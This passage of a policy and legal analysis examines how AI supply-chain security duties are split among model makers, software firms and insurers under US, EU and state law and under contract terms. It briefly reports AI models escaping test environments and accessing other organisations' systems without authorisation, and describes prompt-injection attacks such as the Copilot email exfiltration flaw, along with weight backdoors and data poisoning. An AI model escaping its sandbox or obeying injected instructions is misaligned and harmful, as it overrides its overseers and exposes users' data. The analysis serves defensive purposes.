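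A CMMC certificate is therefore evidence about the systems that hold the information, not about the safety of the products the contractor sells. If the software company kept sensitive defence documents on its servers, an assessor could check who had access to them, but would not check whether the model company had looked for poisoned text in its training data. If the software company sent those documents to a hosted model, the cloud service that processed them would also need to meet the government's security requirements.

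Congress tried to fill this gap in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025. Section 1513 directs the department to write a security framework for the AI it buys, covering risks such as data poisoning, tampering and theft. The framework is for companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI under defence contracts, which can include both the model company and the software company. It also treats a model's weights as part of the technology to be protected. Section 1512 orders a separate policy on the security of the department's own AI systems.

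Section 1513 requires the department to build the new framework on existing ones such as CMMC and write it into its purchasing rules. This could spare contractors a second, unrelated set of assessments. But CMMC covers stored information and access to it, and assessors who know how to check those would need different skills to check a model for poisoned data. Contractors have no duties under section 1513 until the department turns the framework into contract terms.

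### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the government also obtained promises directly from companies that build AI, when President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI in general. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which later reports list as SpaceX.

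*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of controls in the two-page accord. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent auditor or evaluator should also assess them. An independent committee of the company's board should receive reports from everyone involved and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

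On 3 December the White House published deadlines for these promises. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire their auditors and announce plans for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. Nobody has set a deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

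The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the accord leaves open the possibility that lawmakers might eventually turn its measures into law.

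Some of this would help acquirers. The companies promised to ensure that their models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways, which matters to anyone who gives an AI agent access to payment systems or customer files. The promise responds to earlier incidents. Mascellino reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents of models going beyond their test environments.

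But the accord is mainly about what a model might do, and acquirers also need to know how secure the model itself is. None of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, specifically covers theft of weights, poisoned training data, notice of model changes or customers' vulnerability reports. An auditor could find that a company does very well at monitoring its model's ability to help with cyberattacks, without examining who can copy the weights. The accord also leaves out parts of the supply chain. Microsoft and Amazon have not signed it, so an agency that uses a signatory's model through either company's cloud would need separate evidence about the cloud service.

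The auditors will report to a committee of the company's board, and customers may never see their findings. A federal agency could require the company to share those findings as a condition of purchase, which would give the agency evidence from outside the company without a new law. Each company can still decide how much its auditor examines, so the contract should require the audit to cover access to the model weights and checks on the training data, and the agency should ask for the results before it renews.

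## Which divisions does legislation impose?

Legislation can bind a company regardless of what its customers ask for, whereas purchasing rules affect only companies that want the government's business. The European Union has gone furthest in dividing the work by law. Its AI Act sets separate duties for companies that make models, companies that build systems and companies that use those systems, and its Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of software and connected devices in general. California, New York and Illinois have narrower laws on companies that develop the most capable models.

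Many of these duties have not started. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Legislators explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The position in December 2026 is as follows:

| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
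|---|---|---|
| Publish safety frameworks and report incidents in California (SB 53) | Developers of frontier models | Since January 2026 |
| Inform companies that build on a model (AI Act, Article 53) | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Since 2 August 2025 |
| Protect the most capable models (AI Act, Article 55) | Providers of models with systemic risk | Since 2 August 2025 |
| Report exploited vulnerabilities (Cyber Resilience Act) | Manufacturers of software and devices | Since 11 September 2026 |
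| Similar duties to California's in New York (RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) | Large frontier developers | From January 2027, with audits in Illinois from 2028 |
| Check third-party components (Cyber Resilience Act) | Manufacturers of software and devices | From 11 December 2027 |
| Secure high-risk AI systems and make agreements with suppliers (AI Act, Articles 15 and 25) | Providers of high-risk systems, and their suppliers | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

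The Commission could not enforce the rules on models until 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Producers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Roles under the AI Act

Under the AI Act, a provider is a company that develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer is a company that uses an AI system in its work. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes three levels of responsibility: model providers, system providers and deployers. In the claims example, these are the model company, the software company and the insurer.

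Most of the duties on systems apply only to high-risk ones. A system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one, or if its purpose falls within one of eight areas listed in the Act's Annex III. In insurance, the annex lists only risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover. An assistant that settles motor claims is not on the list, so Articles 15 and 25 would not apply to it even after December 2027. The insurer would still depend on its contract for most of its protection.

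Suppose the software company also sells a pricing assistant that reads applicants' medical letters and proposes health insurance premiums. This assistant is high-risk, and the software company is its provider.

If the software company starts selling the pricing assistant before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will not apply to it until its design changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The Omnibus doesn't specify whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant design change. The parties could easily disagree about this, because the model company may replace a hosted model several times a year.

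### Security of high-risk systems

The European Commission's *Article 15* sets out the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements that the Act places on a high-risk system throughout its life. The system must cope with errors and faults, such as a badly scanned letter, and resist outsiders who try to change its outputs by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, misleading inputs and attacks on confidentiality.

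NIST's table doesn't specify who does each task, but the AI Act makes the software company responsible for all of these measures. The software company can't carry them all out itself, because only the model company can check a hosted model's training data.

The words "where appropriate" give this requirement some flexibility. The Joint Research Centre (2023), the Commission's scientific service, studied the requirement while the Act was still a proposal. It concluded that a provider might be able to comply with safeguards outside the model, even though methods for securing models themselves have limits. For example, the software company could write code that rejects any premium outside a range set by the insurer. The Joint Research Centre also warned that compliance might be impossible for some high-risk systems that use emerging AI technologies. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial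 Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in both Article 15 and the security rules for models.

The insurer has fewer duties as a deployer. Under Article 26, it must follow the provider's instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell the provider about serious incidents. The duty to follow instructions could matter for security. If the instructions require customers to close former employees' accounts, an insurer that leaves them open may break the law as well as its contract.

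### The agreement with suppliers

The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25* requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to have a written agreement with each third party that supplies an AI model, tool, service or other component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the EU AI Act.

NIST suggests an agreement between the acquirer and one or both producers. The Act requires one between the system's provider and its suppliers, so the insurer is not a party. The required agreement covers the help that suppliers must give, but it doesn't have to name who performs each security task or how they will attest to it. The software company and the model company could use a responsibility matrix for that, but the Act does not require one.

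The Omnibus added "AI model" to the list of supplies and introduced fines for breaching this duty. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower). The fines apply to "providers and operators". The AI model producer is a provider under the Act, but the maker of an ordinary program that extracts text from letters may be neither, even though it also needs an agreement.

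Schnurr suggests that suppliers could help with Article 15 by sharing information such as possible vulnerabilities, existing safeguards, and updates or patches as they become available. He recommends that the model company send news of a patch without being asked, because the software company may not know the patch exists, and that the software company request other information when it needs it, for example after an incident. Details of a vulnerability could help an attacker, so the model company could instead show them to a trusted third party, which would check the model company's safeguards and report to the software company.

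The provider of a high-risk system must also keep the system's automatically generated logs, but only those it controls. Schnurr points out that a provider using a hosted model usually has no access to the logs kept by the company hosting it. If the pricing assistant produces a strange premium, the software company may have only part of the record unless its agreement entitles it to the rest.

The Act is less clear about longer chains, such as when the software company gets the model through a cloud platform. Read literally, Article 25 calls for an agreement with the supplier of every model used in the system. Schnurr argues that only suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system should have this duty. Each would then obtain what it needs from its own suppliers, so the platform would ask the model company for information and pass it on to the software company.

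This would be much more practical than requiring the software company to find and sign up every company further up the chain. But Schnurr acknowledges that the Act largely does not specify what those suppliers owe one another. If the model company refuses to help the platform, the software company could lack the information it needs to meet its legal duty, so it should check the platform's own contract before choosing that platform.

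Suppliers can also resist excessive demands. Schnurr reads the Act as limiting requests to what the provider needs to meet a specific legal duty. The software company could ask how the model company tests for data poisoning, but probably not for a copy of all the training data. Under a recital, which explains the Act but isn't binding by itself, suppliers should not have to compromise their trade secrets.

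Suppliers of free and open-source software are exempt from the agreement unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. The volunteers who maintain a free text extractor therefore owe the software company nothing under Article 25, but the producer of a free open-weight model might. The US attestation rules, by contrast, exempted all free software. It's unclear how the exception for models would work in practice, because a software company that downloads weights from a public website may never have been in touch with their producer. On Schnurr's reading, the producer would have no duty without a direct contract, and a standard licence that comes with the download may not count as a contract about that particular high-risk system.

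### How a buyer becomes a provider

Under Article 25, a company takes on a provider's duties for a high-risk system in three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

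The insurer could do the last of these without writing any code. If its staff began uploading health insurance applications to the motor claims assistant and used the replies to set premiums, the insurer would become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then have to secure software it didn't write and may not be able to inspect. The Act allows the parties to allocate the obligations differently by contract in the case of rebranding, but not in the other two situations.

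The original provider is no longer the provider of that system but has to help the new one. Since the Omnibus, this help expressly includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, where relevant. The software company can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn the assistant into a high-risk system. The insurer should check for such a statement before it tries a new use, because if there is one, it could end up with all the duties and no right to help.

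A brief disclaimer may not be enough to keep a supplier out of the high-risk rules. Gardhouse and colleagues describe draft Commission guidelines from May 2026 that require providers of general-purpose AI systems to exclude high-risk uses consistently in their instructions, contracts and terms of service. If those materials show that high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, the system counts as high-risk despite the disclaimer. For example, a software company that advertised a general assistant to health insurers for pricing could not avoid the rules with one line in its terms forbidding that use.

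### Information about models

The model company has some duties even if nobody uses its model in a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model to give companies that intend to build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act. The provider must keep this information up to date. The claims assistant's software company can therefore ask for this information now.

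*Annex XII*, published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the minimum contents of the provider's documentation, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, number of parameters and licence, and the software it works with. Where applicable, the provider must also describe the type and provenance of the training data and how it selected and prepared the data. This goes further than NIST's profile, which recommends only that producers consider disclosing the provenance of training data.

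The annex is much weaker on security. It doesn't list the results of simulated attacks, known vulnerabilities, or notice before a model changes. The software company could argue that it needs some of these to understand the model's limitations, but the model company could reply that it has supplied everything the annex lists and that the rest is confidential. A contract is a more reliable way for the software company to get them.

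According to the law firm Kennedys, model providers that sign the European Commission's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI promise to supply the information within 14 days of a request. The Code's *Transparency Chapter* (2025) includes a form that marks which items are for companies building on the model and which are for authorities. Dastra's *Model Documentation Form* reproduces this form, which has an entry for evidence of the model's authenticity. For downloaded weights, that evidence could be a cryptographic hash.

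Producers of open-source models are exempt from the Article 53 duty to give the software company documentation if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on use, unless the model poses systemic risk. Oddly, exempt producers may still need a written agreement under Article 25 if their model is part of a high-risk system.

The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) accepts complaints from companies that build systems on these models, such as a software company that receives too little information from its model supplier. Complainants must explain the alleged breach and identify themselves, so a small software company may hesitate to complain about a supplier it can't easily replace. An insurer that only uses the finished assistant can't use this channel.

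### Security of the most capable models

Some general-purpose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning their capabilities could cause large-scale harm, for example to public health or security. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, the providers of these models must test them against attacks, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. They must also protect the models and their physical infrastructure.

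Article 55 requires an "adequate" level of protection without defining it, so the Code of Practice supplies the detail. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarises the aim as preventing unauthorised release, access or theft throughout the model's life. Each signatory sets a security goal naming the kinds of attacker it intends to stop. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the measures a signatory needs depend on that goal. A company that prepares for criminal gangs and dishonest employees will need less protection than one that also prepares for foreign intelligence services.

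The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) lists measures for protecting model weights. A signatory encrypts the weights, keeps a register of everywhere it stores them, limits who and what can reach them, and checks the background of staff with access. It also looks for signs of tampering in its training data and has outsiders review its security. Signatories may use other measures that achieve the same objectives. The listed measures closely match NIST's tasks PS.1.3 and PW.3.1, but here they support a legal requirement.

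The chapter exempts a model from the security measures if it is less capable than a model whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense for theft, since a thief could get a better model for free. It is less helpful to the insurer, which also needs to know that nobody has altered the weights. An intruder who planted a backdoor in an older hosted model could cause wrong payments even if better models were free to download. The Code's exemption doesn't remove the provider's duty under Article 55, but the insurer shouldn't assume that a signatory applies these measures to every model it sells.

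According to the recitals of the Omnibus, following the Code does not give providers a presumption that they comply with the Act, although Gardhouse and colleagues write that it does. Providers that sign the Code commit to following it and may use it to show how they comply, but the Commission can still examine whether they have done enough. Incident reports go to the authorities, so customers who want to hear promptly about a theft of weights need a contract that requires the provider to tell them.

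### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to "products with digital elements", which are hardware or software that can connect to a device or network. It covers ordinary software as well as AI. An assistant that the insurer's staff use only through a web browser would generally fall outside the Act, but the Act would cover a plug-in that they install. It would also cover the software company's own remote service if the plug-in needs that service to work.

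The company that sells the product under its own name counts as its manufacturer. From 11 December 2027, it must exercise due diligence when it uses third-party components, including free ones, so that they don't compromise the product's security. If it finds a vulnerability in a component, it must tell whoever makes or maintains that component and fix the problem in its own product. It must also keep a software bill of materials covering at least the main components.

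The manufacturer must therefore check a component even when the component's maker owes the manufacturer no information. It isn't entirely clear whether a model's weights count as a software component, because the Act defines software as computer code and weights are numbers. A cautious manufacturer would treat the weights as a software component and record the tests it was able to run.

The reporting duty already applies, including to products sold before December 2027. When a manufacturer learns that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must send a first warning within 24 hours to the national incident response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must provide more detail within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available. It must also inform affected users, so the insurer would have a legal right to a warning even if its contract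 did not provide for one.

The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as any weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, so it may cover prompt injection. If a hidden instruction in a claimant's letter causes the plug-in to recommend full payment, the software company may have to report it within 24 hours. Reporting every such letter would soon overwhelm both the company and the authorities. The Act doesn't set a threshold for reporting, but a sensible one might be an attack that works repeatedly or gets past a safeguard in the code.

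The 24 hours start only when the software company learns of the problem, so a late warning from the model company would delay the warning to the insurer without making the software company miss its legal deadline.

The two EU laws overlap for high-risk systems. Under a rule that the Omnibus has now copied into the AI Act, a system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements can count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The manufacturer's declaration of conformity has to show that the product reaches the required level of protection. This should save the software company from proving its cybersecurity twice, although it would still have to meet the AI Act's requirements for accuracy and robustness.

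### State laws in the US

California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which are companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks and how they protect the weights of unreleased models from theft and alteration. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, has compared the requirements for such a framework under the EU's Code of Practice and SB 53.

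A frontier developer must also publish a short report with each new model, including the model's intended uses, any general restrictions and a way to contact the company. It must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow, and theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury. If someone copied the weights of the model behind the claims assistant and nobody was hurt, this part of SB 53 would not require the model company to tell the state or the insurer.

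*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that New York's law will require developers with over $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois has a similar law, which *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

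SB 53 leaves a model company's relations with its customers almost entirely to contract. It requires nothing like the EU's written agreement, and the duties it creates are owed to the state, the public and the company's own employees. The duties reported for New York and Illinois follow the same pattern. None of these duties would require the model company to notify the software company of a new model, help it test the assistant or answer its questions about training data. The published frameworks can still help the software company negotiate, because it can ask the model company to repeat in a contract what it has already told the public. From 2028, the software company could also ask for the findings of the Illinois audit.

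### Where the legal roles differ from NIST's

The closest legal equivalents of NIST's three roles are in the table below.

| NIST role | EU AI Act | Cyber Resilience Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model producer (the model company) | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Supplier of a component, or manufacturer if it sells its own software | Frontier developer, if its model is large enough |
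| AI system producer (the software company) | Provider of an AI system | Manufacturer, if customers install its software | No role |
| AI system acquirer (the insurer) | Deployer | User | No role |

The Act's roles match NIST's least well for fine-tuning, which NIST counts as part of model development. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) treats fine-tuners as a separate group in the chain, but the Act has no such role. Commission guidance from July 2025, discussed in CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, suggests that a company that modifies a model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

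Few software companies will come close to training a model enough to become its provider under EU law. If a model company trained its model on 15 trillion tokens and a software company trained it on another 60 million from old insurance claims, the extra training would use about 0.0004% of the original computing power. The software company would remain only a system provider, but it would still have new weights to protect and new training data to check. A contract that assigned model security to "the model provider" would therefore make the model company responsible for fine-tuned weights it may never have seen.

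A company's legal role can also change while its NIST role stays the same. An insurer that uses the motor claims assistant to price health insurance is still an acquirer in NIST's terms, since it has developed nothing, but the AI Act makes it a provider. Cloud platforms have no role of their own in either NIST's scheme or the AI Act. The Act may treat the same platform as a supplier to one customer and as the provider of a finished system to another.

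The parties can avoid some of this confusion by assigning duties in the matrix to named companies and recording each company's legal role separately. The insurer could also agree to tell the software company before using the assistant for a new purpose, so they can check whether either company's role will change.

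## Who bears the loss when a practice fails?

A responsibility matrix assigns the work, but other clauses in the same contract determine who pays if someone fails to do it. Most technology suppliers limit how much they can owe a customer. If an intruder copies claimants' letters from the model company's servers, the model company may owe far less than the breach costs, leaving the software company, the insurer and the claimants to bear the rest.

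### The suppliers' standard terms

The large suppliers publish terms that apply to all business customers who haven't negotiated their own. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their own models, while Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to other companies' models through their clouds.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* were on its website in November 2026, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, last updated its customer agreement in June 2026. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement limits liability, and ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, reports the same limit in the January 2026 version. Microsoft's 2023 customer agreement has a similar limit, as does an edition of the Google Cloud terms that seems to predate October 2025.

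| Company | What it promises on security | What it leaves to the customer | The most it normally pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | To follow its Security Measures and provide its latest audit reports once a year on request | All activity under the account, and checking that outputs are accurate and suitable | What the customer paid in the previous 12 months |
| Anthropic | To protect customers' content as it protects its own confidential information, with at least reasonable care | All activity under the account, and deciding when a person should review outputs | Fees from the previous 12 months |
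| AWS | "Reasonable and appropriate measures" to help customers secure their content | Configuring the services, and securing and backing up accounts and content | Fees from the previous 12 months for the service at fault |
| Google Cloud | Technical, organisational and physical measures to protect customers' data | Supporting its own applications and making reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised use | Fees from the previous 12 months for the type of service involved |
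| Microsoft | Services that meet its service-level agreement, plus separate data protection terms | Controlling who uses the products and how | Subscription fees from the previous 12 months for the product involved |

OpenAI's main agreement has the most specific security terms of the five. In a separate document, its Security Measures, OpenAI promises a penetration test at least once a year and logical separation of customers' data. It can change these measures, and a customer who finds that a change seriously weakens security has five business days to end the contract. A software company could easily miss that deadline, and even if it noticed the change in time, it could hardly move the claims assistant to another model within a week.

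The promises mostly concern customers' data. None of the five main agreements specifically commits the supplier to check training data for poisoning, scan models for backdoors or tell customers that someone has stolen a model's weights. The agreements also give little protection against model changes. OpenAI promises notice of an update that materially reduces what its services can do, and AWS promises 12 months' notice before it discontinues a material function that a customer uses, with exceptions for emergencies. A new model that works just as well but assesses claims differently might not trigger either promise.

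All five companies also exclude indirect losses. Direct losses are those that follow naturally from the failure, though legal systems draw the line differently. The cost of restoring damaged files is likely to be direct. Profits the insurer loses because customers no longer trust it are usually excluded, and several agreements expressly exclude lost profits or revenue.

The exceptions differ in what they let a customer recover after a breach. If OpenAI fails to follow its Security Measures, the customer can claim indirect losses too, but the 12-month limit still applies unless OpenAI was grossly negligent or acted deliberately. Microsoft's 2023 agreement lifts the limit for breaches of confidentiality but keeps it for customers' data, which an intruder is most likely to want. AWS excludes any liability for the value of a customer's content. The only exception Anthropic lists to its limit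 is for indemnities.

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses from a third party's claim. All five suppliers will defend customers against certain intellectual property claims, but none will defend them against claims about a security failure. The customer gives a broader indemnity in return. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, the customer must cover third-party claims related to the application it built, and the 12-month limit does not apply to that duty. If a claimant sued OpenAI over a leak from the claims assistant, the software company might have to pay for OpenAI's defence.

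Anthropic asks customers to cover claims related to their inputs, which include a claimant's letter. But customers don't have to cover a claim to the extent that Anthropic's breach of contract caused it. Google Cloud makes the same exception, but OpenAI's clause doesn't include it. The software company should ask for this exception, since otherwise it could end up paying for its supplier's mistakes.

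These are standard terms, and a large customer can often negotiate better ones. A common compromise is a separate, higher limit for data breaches, such as three times the annual fees. A small software company paying by credit card has little chance of getting this.

### How the limits add up

Suppose the insurer pays the software company $300,000 a year, and the software company pays the model company $200,000. Both contracts limit liability to 12 months' fees and exclude lost revenue. An intruder then breaks into the model company's servers and copies letters from 40,000 claimants. The insurer spends $25 per claimant on notices, a telephone helpline and credit monitoring, or $1 million in all, and loses another $500,000 when customers leave.

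The insurer can claim the $1 million from the software company but recovers only $300,000. The software company then claims that $300,000 from the model company and recovers $200,000.

| Company | What it loses | Share of the $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | $1,200,000 | 80% |
| Software company | $100,000 | 7% |
| Model company | $200,000 | 13% |

Only the model company could have kept the intruder out, but it bears about an eighth of the loss. The software company did nothing wrong but loses $100,000, because it agreed to a higher liability limit with its customer than with its supplier. If an arbitrator decided that the software company's payment to the insurer was an indirect loss, it would recover nothing from the model company and lose the full $300,000.

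A limit based on past fees is also lowest when a product is new. If the software company had paid only its first $15,000 when the breach happened, the model company would owe it at most $15,000, even if the assistant had already processed thousands of old claims as a test.

The insurer can't avoid these limits by suing the model company under the software company's contract. Google Cloud's terms, for example, expressly give third parties no benefits. The limits don't bind the claimants, who never signed the contracts. Claimants are most likely to turn to the insurer, because it is the company they dealt with.

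CoSAI describes a Canadian case from 2022 in which an airline's chatbot misstated the airline's policy on bereavement fares to a customer. The airline refused to honour what the chatbot had said, and the customer won $812.02 from the airline. This was an ordinary error rather than a security failure, but an insurer whose assistant had followed a hidden instruction would find it similarly hard to send its customers to the software company for compensation.

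### Why the split affects security

The division of losses also affects whether companies prevent them. Suppose a safeguard would cost the model company $60,000 a year and reduce the annual chance of a $5 million breach by three percentage points. It would save the three companies an average of $150,000 a year (3% of $5 million), leaving them $90,000 a year better off together.

The model company sees a different sum. If its contracts limit what it owes to $500,000, it bears 10% of the loss, and the safeguard saves it only $15,000 a year. It would be spending $60,000 to save $15,000, so it has no financial reason to act. It gains only if

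share of the loss × $150,000 > $60,000

which means a share above 40%. At 60%, for instance, the safeguard would save it $90,000 and leave it $30,000 better off.

The result depends on how many customers the safeguard protects. If the model company had ten customers like this one, each with its own contract and the same risk, a single $60,000 safeguard could save it $150,000. Four such customers would cover the cost. Liability limits should therefore do less harm to safeguards that a model company builds once for everyone, such as encrypting its weights, than to work it has to repeat for each customer, such as investigating suspicious letters or keeping an old model running while one software company finishes its tests.

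The insurer and the software company could also pay the model company to adopt the safeguard. It saves them $135,000 a year together, so they could offer $50,000 towards it and still gain $85,000. The model company would then be $5,000 better off. In practice, the insurer has no contract through which to make the offer, and each customer would prefer to let another customer pay. Anyone who did pay would also need evidence that the model company had spent the money on the safeguard.

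If the model company paid for every loss, the insurer would have too little financial reason to prevent them. Suppose the insurer could spend $35,000 a year on more careful reviews by its claims handlers, which would prevent another $50,000 in losses. It would gain from the reviews only if it bore more than 70% of those losses, while the model company needs to bear more than 40% to gain from its safeguard. No fixed split can make both measures worthwhile, because the two shares add up to more than 100%.

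A contract can solve this by making each party pay for losses caused by its own failure to do an agreed task. The model company would then risk $150,000 by skipping a $60,000 safeguard, and the insurer would risk $50,000 by skipping $35,000 worth of reviews, so both would have a reason to do their work. This is a strong reason to attach a responsibility matrix to the contract, since without one it may be hard to establish who failed to do what. But the matrix won't have this effect if a general limit on liability still leaves the model company with only 10% of the loss, so the parties need to set a higher limit for the tasks in the matrix.

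A higher limit is also worth only as much as the supplier can pay. If the software company has $400,000 in the bank, its promise to cover $5 million is mostly worthless. The insurer could require the company to buy insurance for the difference, or the insurer could accept a lower limit and spend more on its own safeguards.

### Other reasons to act

Suppliers also consider the business they could lose after a breach, as well as what they would owe under their contracts. In the example, the safeguard costs the model company $45,000 a year more than it is expected to save in contractual losses. If a breach would also cost the company $1.5 million in lost business, reducing the chance of one by three percentage points is worth another $45,000, which closes the gap. A large model company could easily lose that much business after a well-publicised theft of customers' letters.

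Reputation is a weaker incentive for security when nobody can tell whose fault a breach was. If a hidden instruction causes the claims assistant to approve false claims, the newspapers will name the insurer, and customers may never learn which model it used. A model company also has less to fear if its competitors have similar problems.

Regulators can fine a company directly, and the limits in its contracts don't reduce the fine. But many of the EU's security duties for AI systems don't apply yet, and California's law is mainly about catastrophic risks. The EU's revised product liability rules, due to take effect in December 2026, cover software but allow only individuals to claim compensation, so the insurer couldn't use them to recover its own costs.

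Cyber insurance spreads the loss, and the company selling the policy can require safeguards or charge less to customers who have them. This works best for safeguards the policyholder controls. If the insurer in the example bought a policy, the seller could require multi-factor authentication for claims handlers but could do little about the model company's training data. After paying a claim, the seller would usually acquire only its customer's rights against the supplier, so the supplier's liability limit would still apply. Some business policies may not cover AI losses at all. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

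Competition seems to have had little effect on liability for security, as all five large suppliers use roughly the same 12-month limit. Competition can improve terms when enough customers refuse to buy without better ones. In 2023 several AI suppliers began promising to defend business customers against copyright claims over what their models produced. OpenAI and Anthropic both exempt these promises from their usual limits, so they can accept large liabilities when they want to. Copyright claims may be easier to accept, though, because the suppliers chose the training data and can control the legal defence. The cost of a security failure, by contrast, depends partly on how carefully the customer built its application.

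### Three failures between companies

In January 2025 the security company Aim Security told Microsoft about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. Copilot used models from OpenAI. A stranger could send an employee an email containing instructions to the assistant. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, it might retrieve the email, follow the instructions and pass private information to the stranger, without the employee clicking on anything.

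OpenAI could perhaps have made its models less likely to obey the email, but it couldn't have removed the risk. Microsoft could do more, because it decided which emails Copilot could read alongside private files and controlled how information could leave the application. It fixed the flaw on its own servers before Aim Security published the details in June 2025, and customers didn't need to do anything. Microsoft knew of no customer whose data had been stolen this way, so the main known cost was the repair, which Microsoft paid for.

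This went fairly well because one company controlled nearly everything that needed fixing. Even so, the repair took several months, during which customers were using an assistant with a serious flaw they hadn't heard about.

A breach of Drift in August 2025 involved more companies and caused their customers much greater losses. Drift is an AI chat product that businesses put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. Many of them connected it to their accounts at Salesforce, which stores customer records. Each connection used a token, a key that let Drift into the account without a password. Attackers stole tokens from Drift's systems and used them to copy records from the Salesforce accounts of hundreds of companies, including security specialists such as Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks. They had first got into a code repository belonging to Salesloft, Drift's owner, several months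 earlier.

Salesloft was in the best position to prevent the breach, by protecting its repository and the tokens. Its customers could have reduced the damage by giving Drift access to fewer records and by keeping passwords and keys out of their customer support messages. Salesforce could have looked for unusually large downloads, but it said the breach didn't result from a flaw in its platform. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the stolen tokens on 20 August.

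The customers then had to work out what the attackers had copied. Cloudflare searched its support records, found 104 of its own access tokens among the stolen data and replaced them all. It also warned the customers whose information had leaked, and accepted responsibility for choosing the tool. Each affected company had to do similar work at its own expense, and how much it could recover from Salesloft would have depended on its contract. The AI product's tokens were valuable because the product had access to a lot of data, though an AI model didn't cause the breach.

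The third case was a dispute over who should fix a known flaw. Anthropic had published a free sample program that let AI models query a common type of database. In June 2025 the security company Trend Micro reported that attackers could use specially written text to make the program run their own database commands. Programmers have known for decades how to prevent this type of flaw. Anthropic replied that it had archived the program in May, meaning it no longer maintained the code, and that it did not plan a fix. By then, developers had copied the code more than 5,000 times.

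Anthropic could have prevented the flaw by writing the program differently. But it had offered the code as an example, and developers who put it into their own products had a duty to check it first, as they would under NIST's task PW.4.4. Trend Micro published repair instructions, but each developer had to find out about the flaw and repair their own copy, and some probably never heard of it. Trend Micro did not report any losses from attacks.

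Both sides had a reasonable argument. If publishing a free example obliged a company to maintain it forever, companies would publish fewer of them. But Anthropic could have repaired its example with a few lines of code, and the repair would have reached at least the developers who still checked the original for updates. Leaving the repair to thousands of developers was much less reliable, even if the duty was properly theirs.

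### Shared responsibility and shared blame

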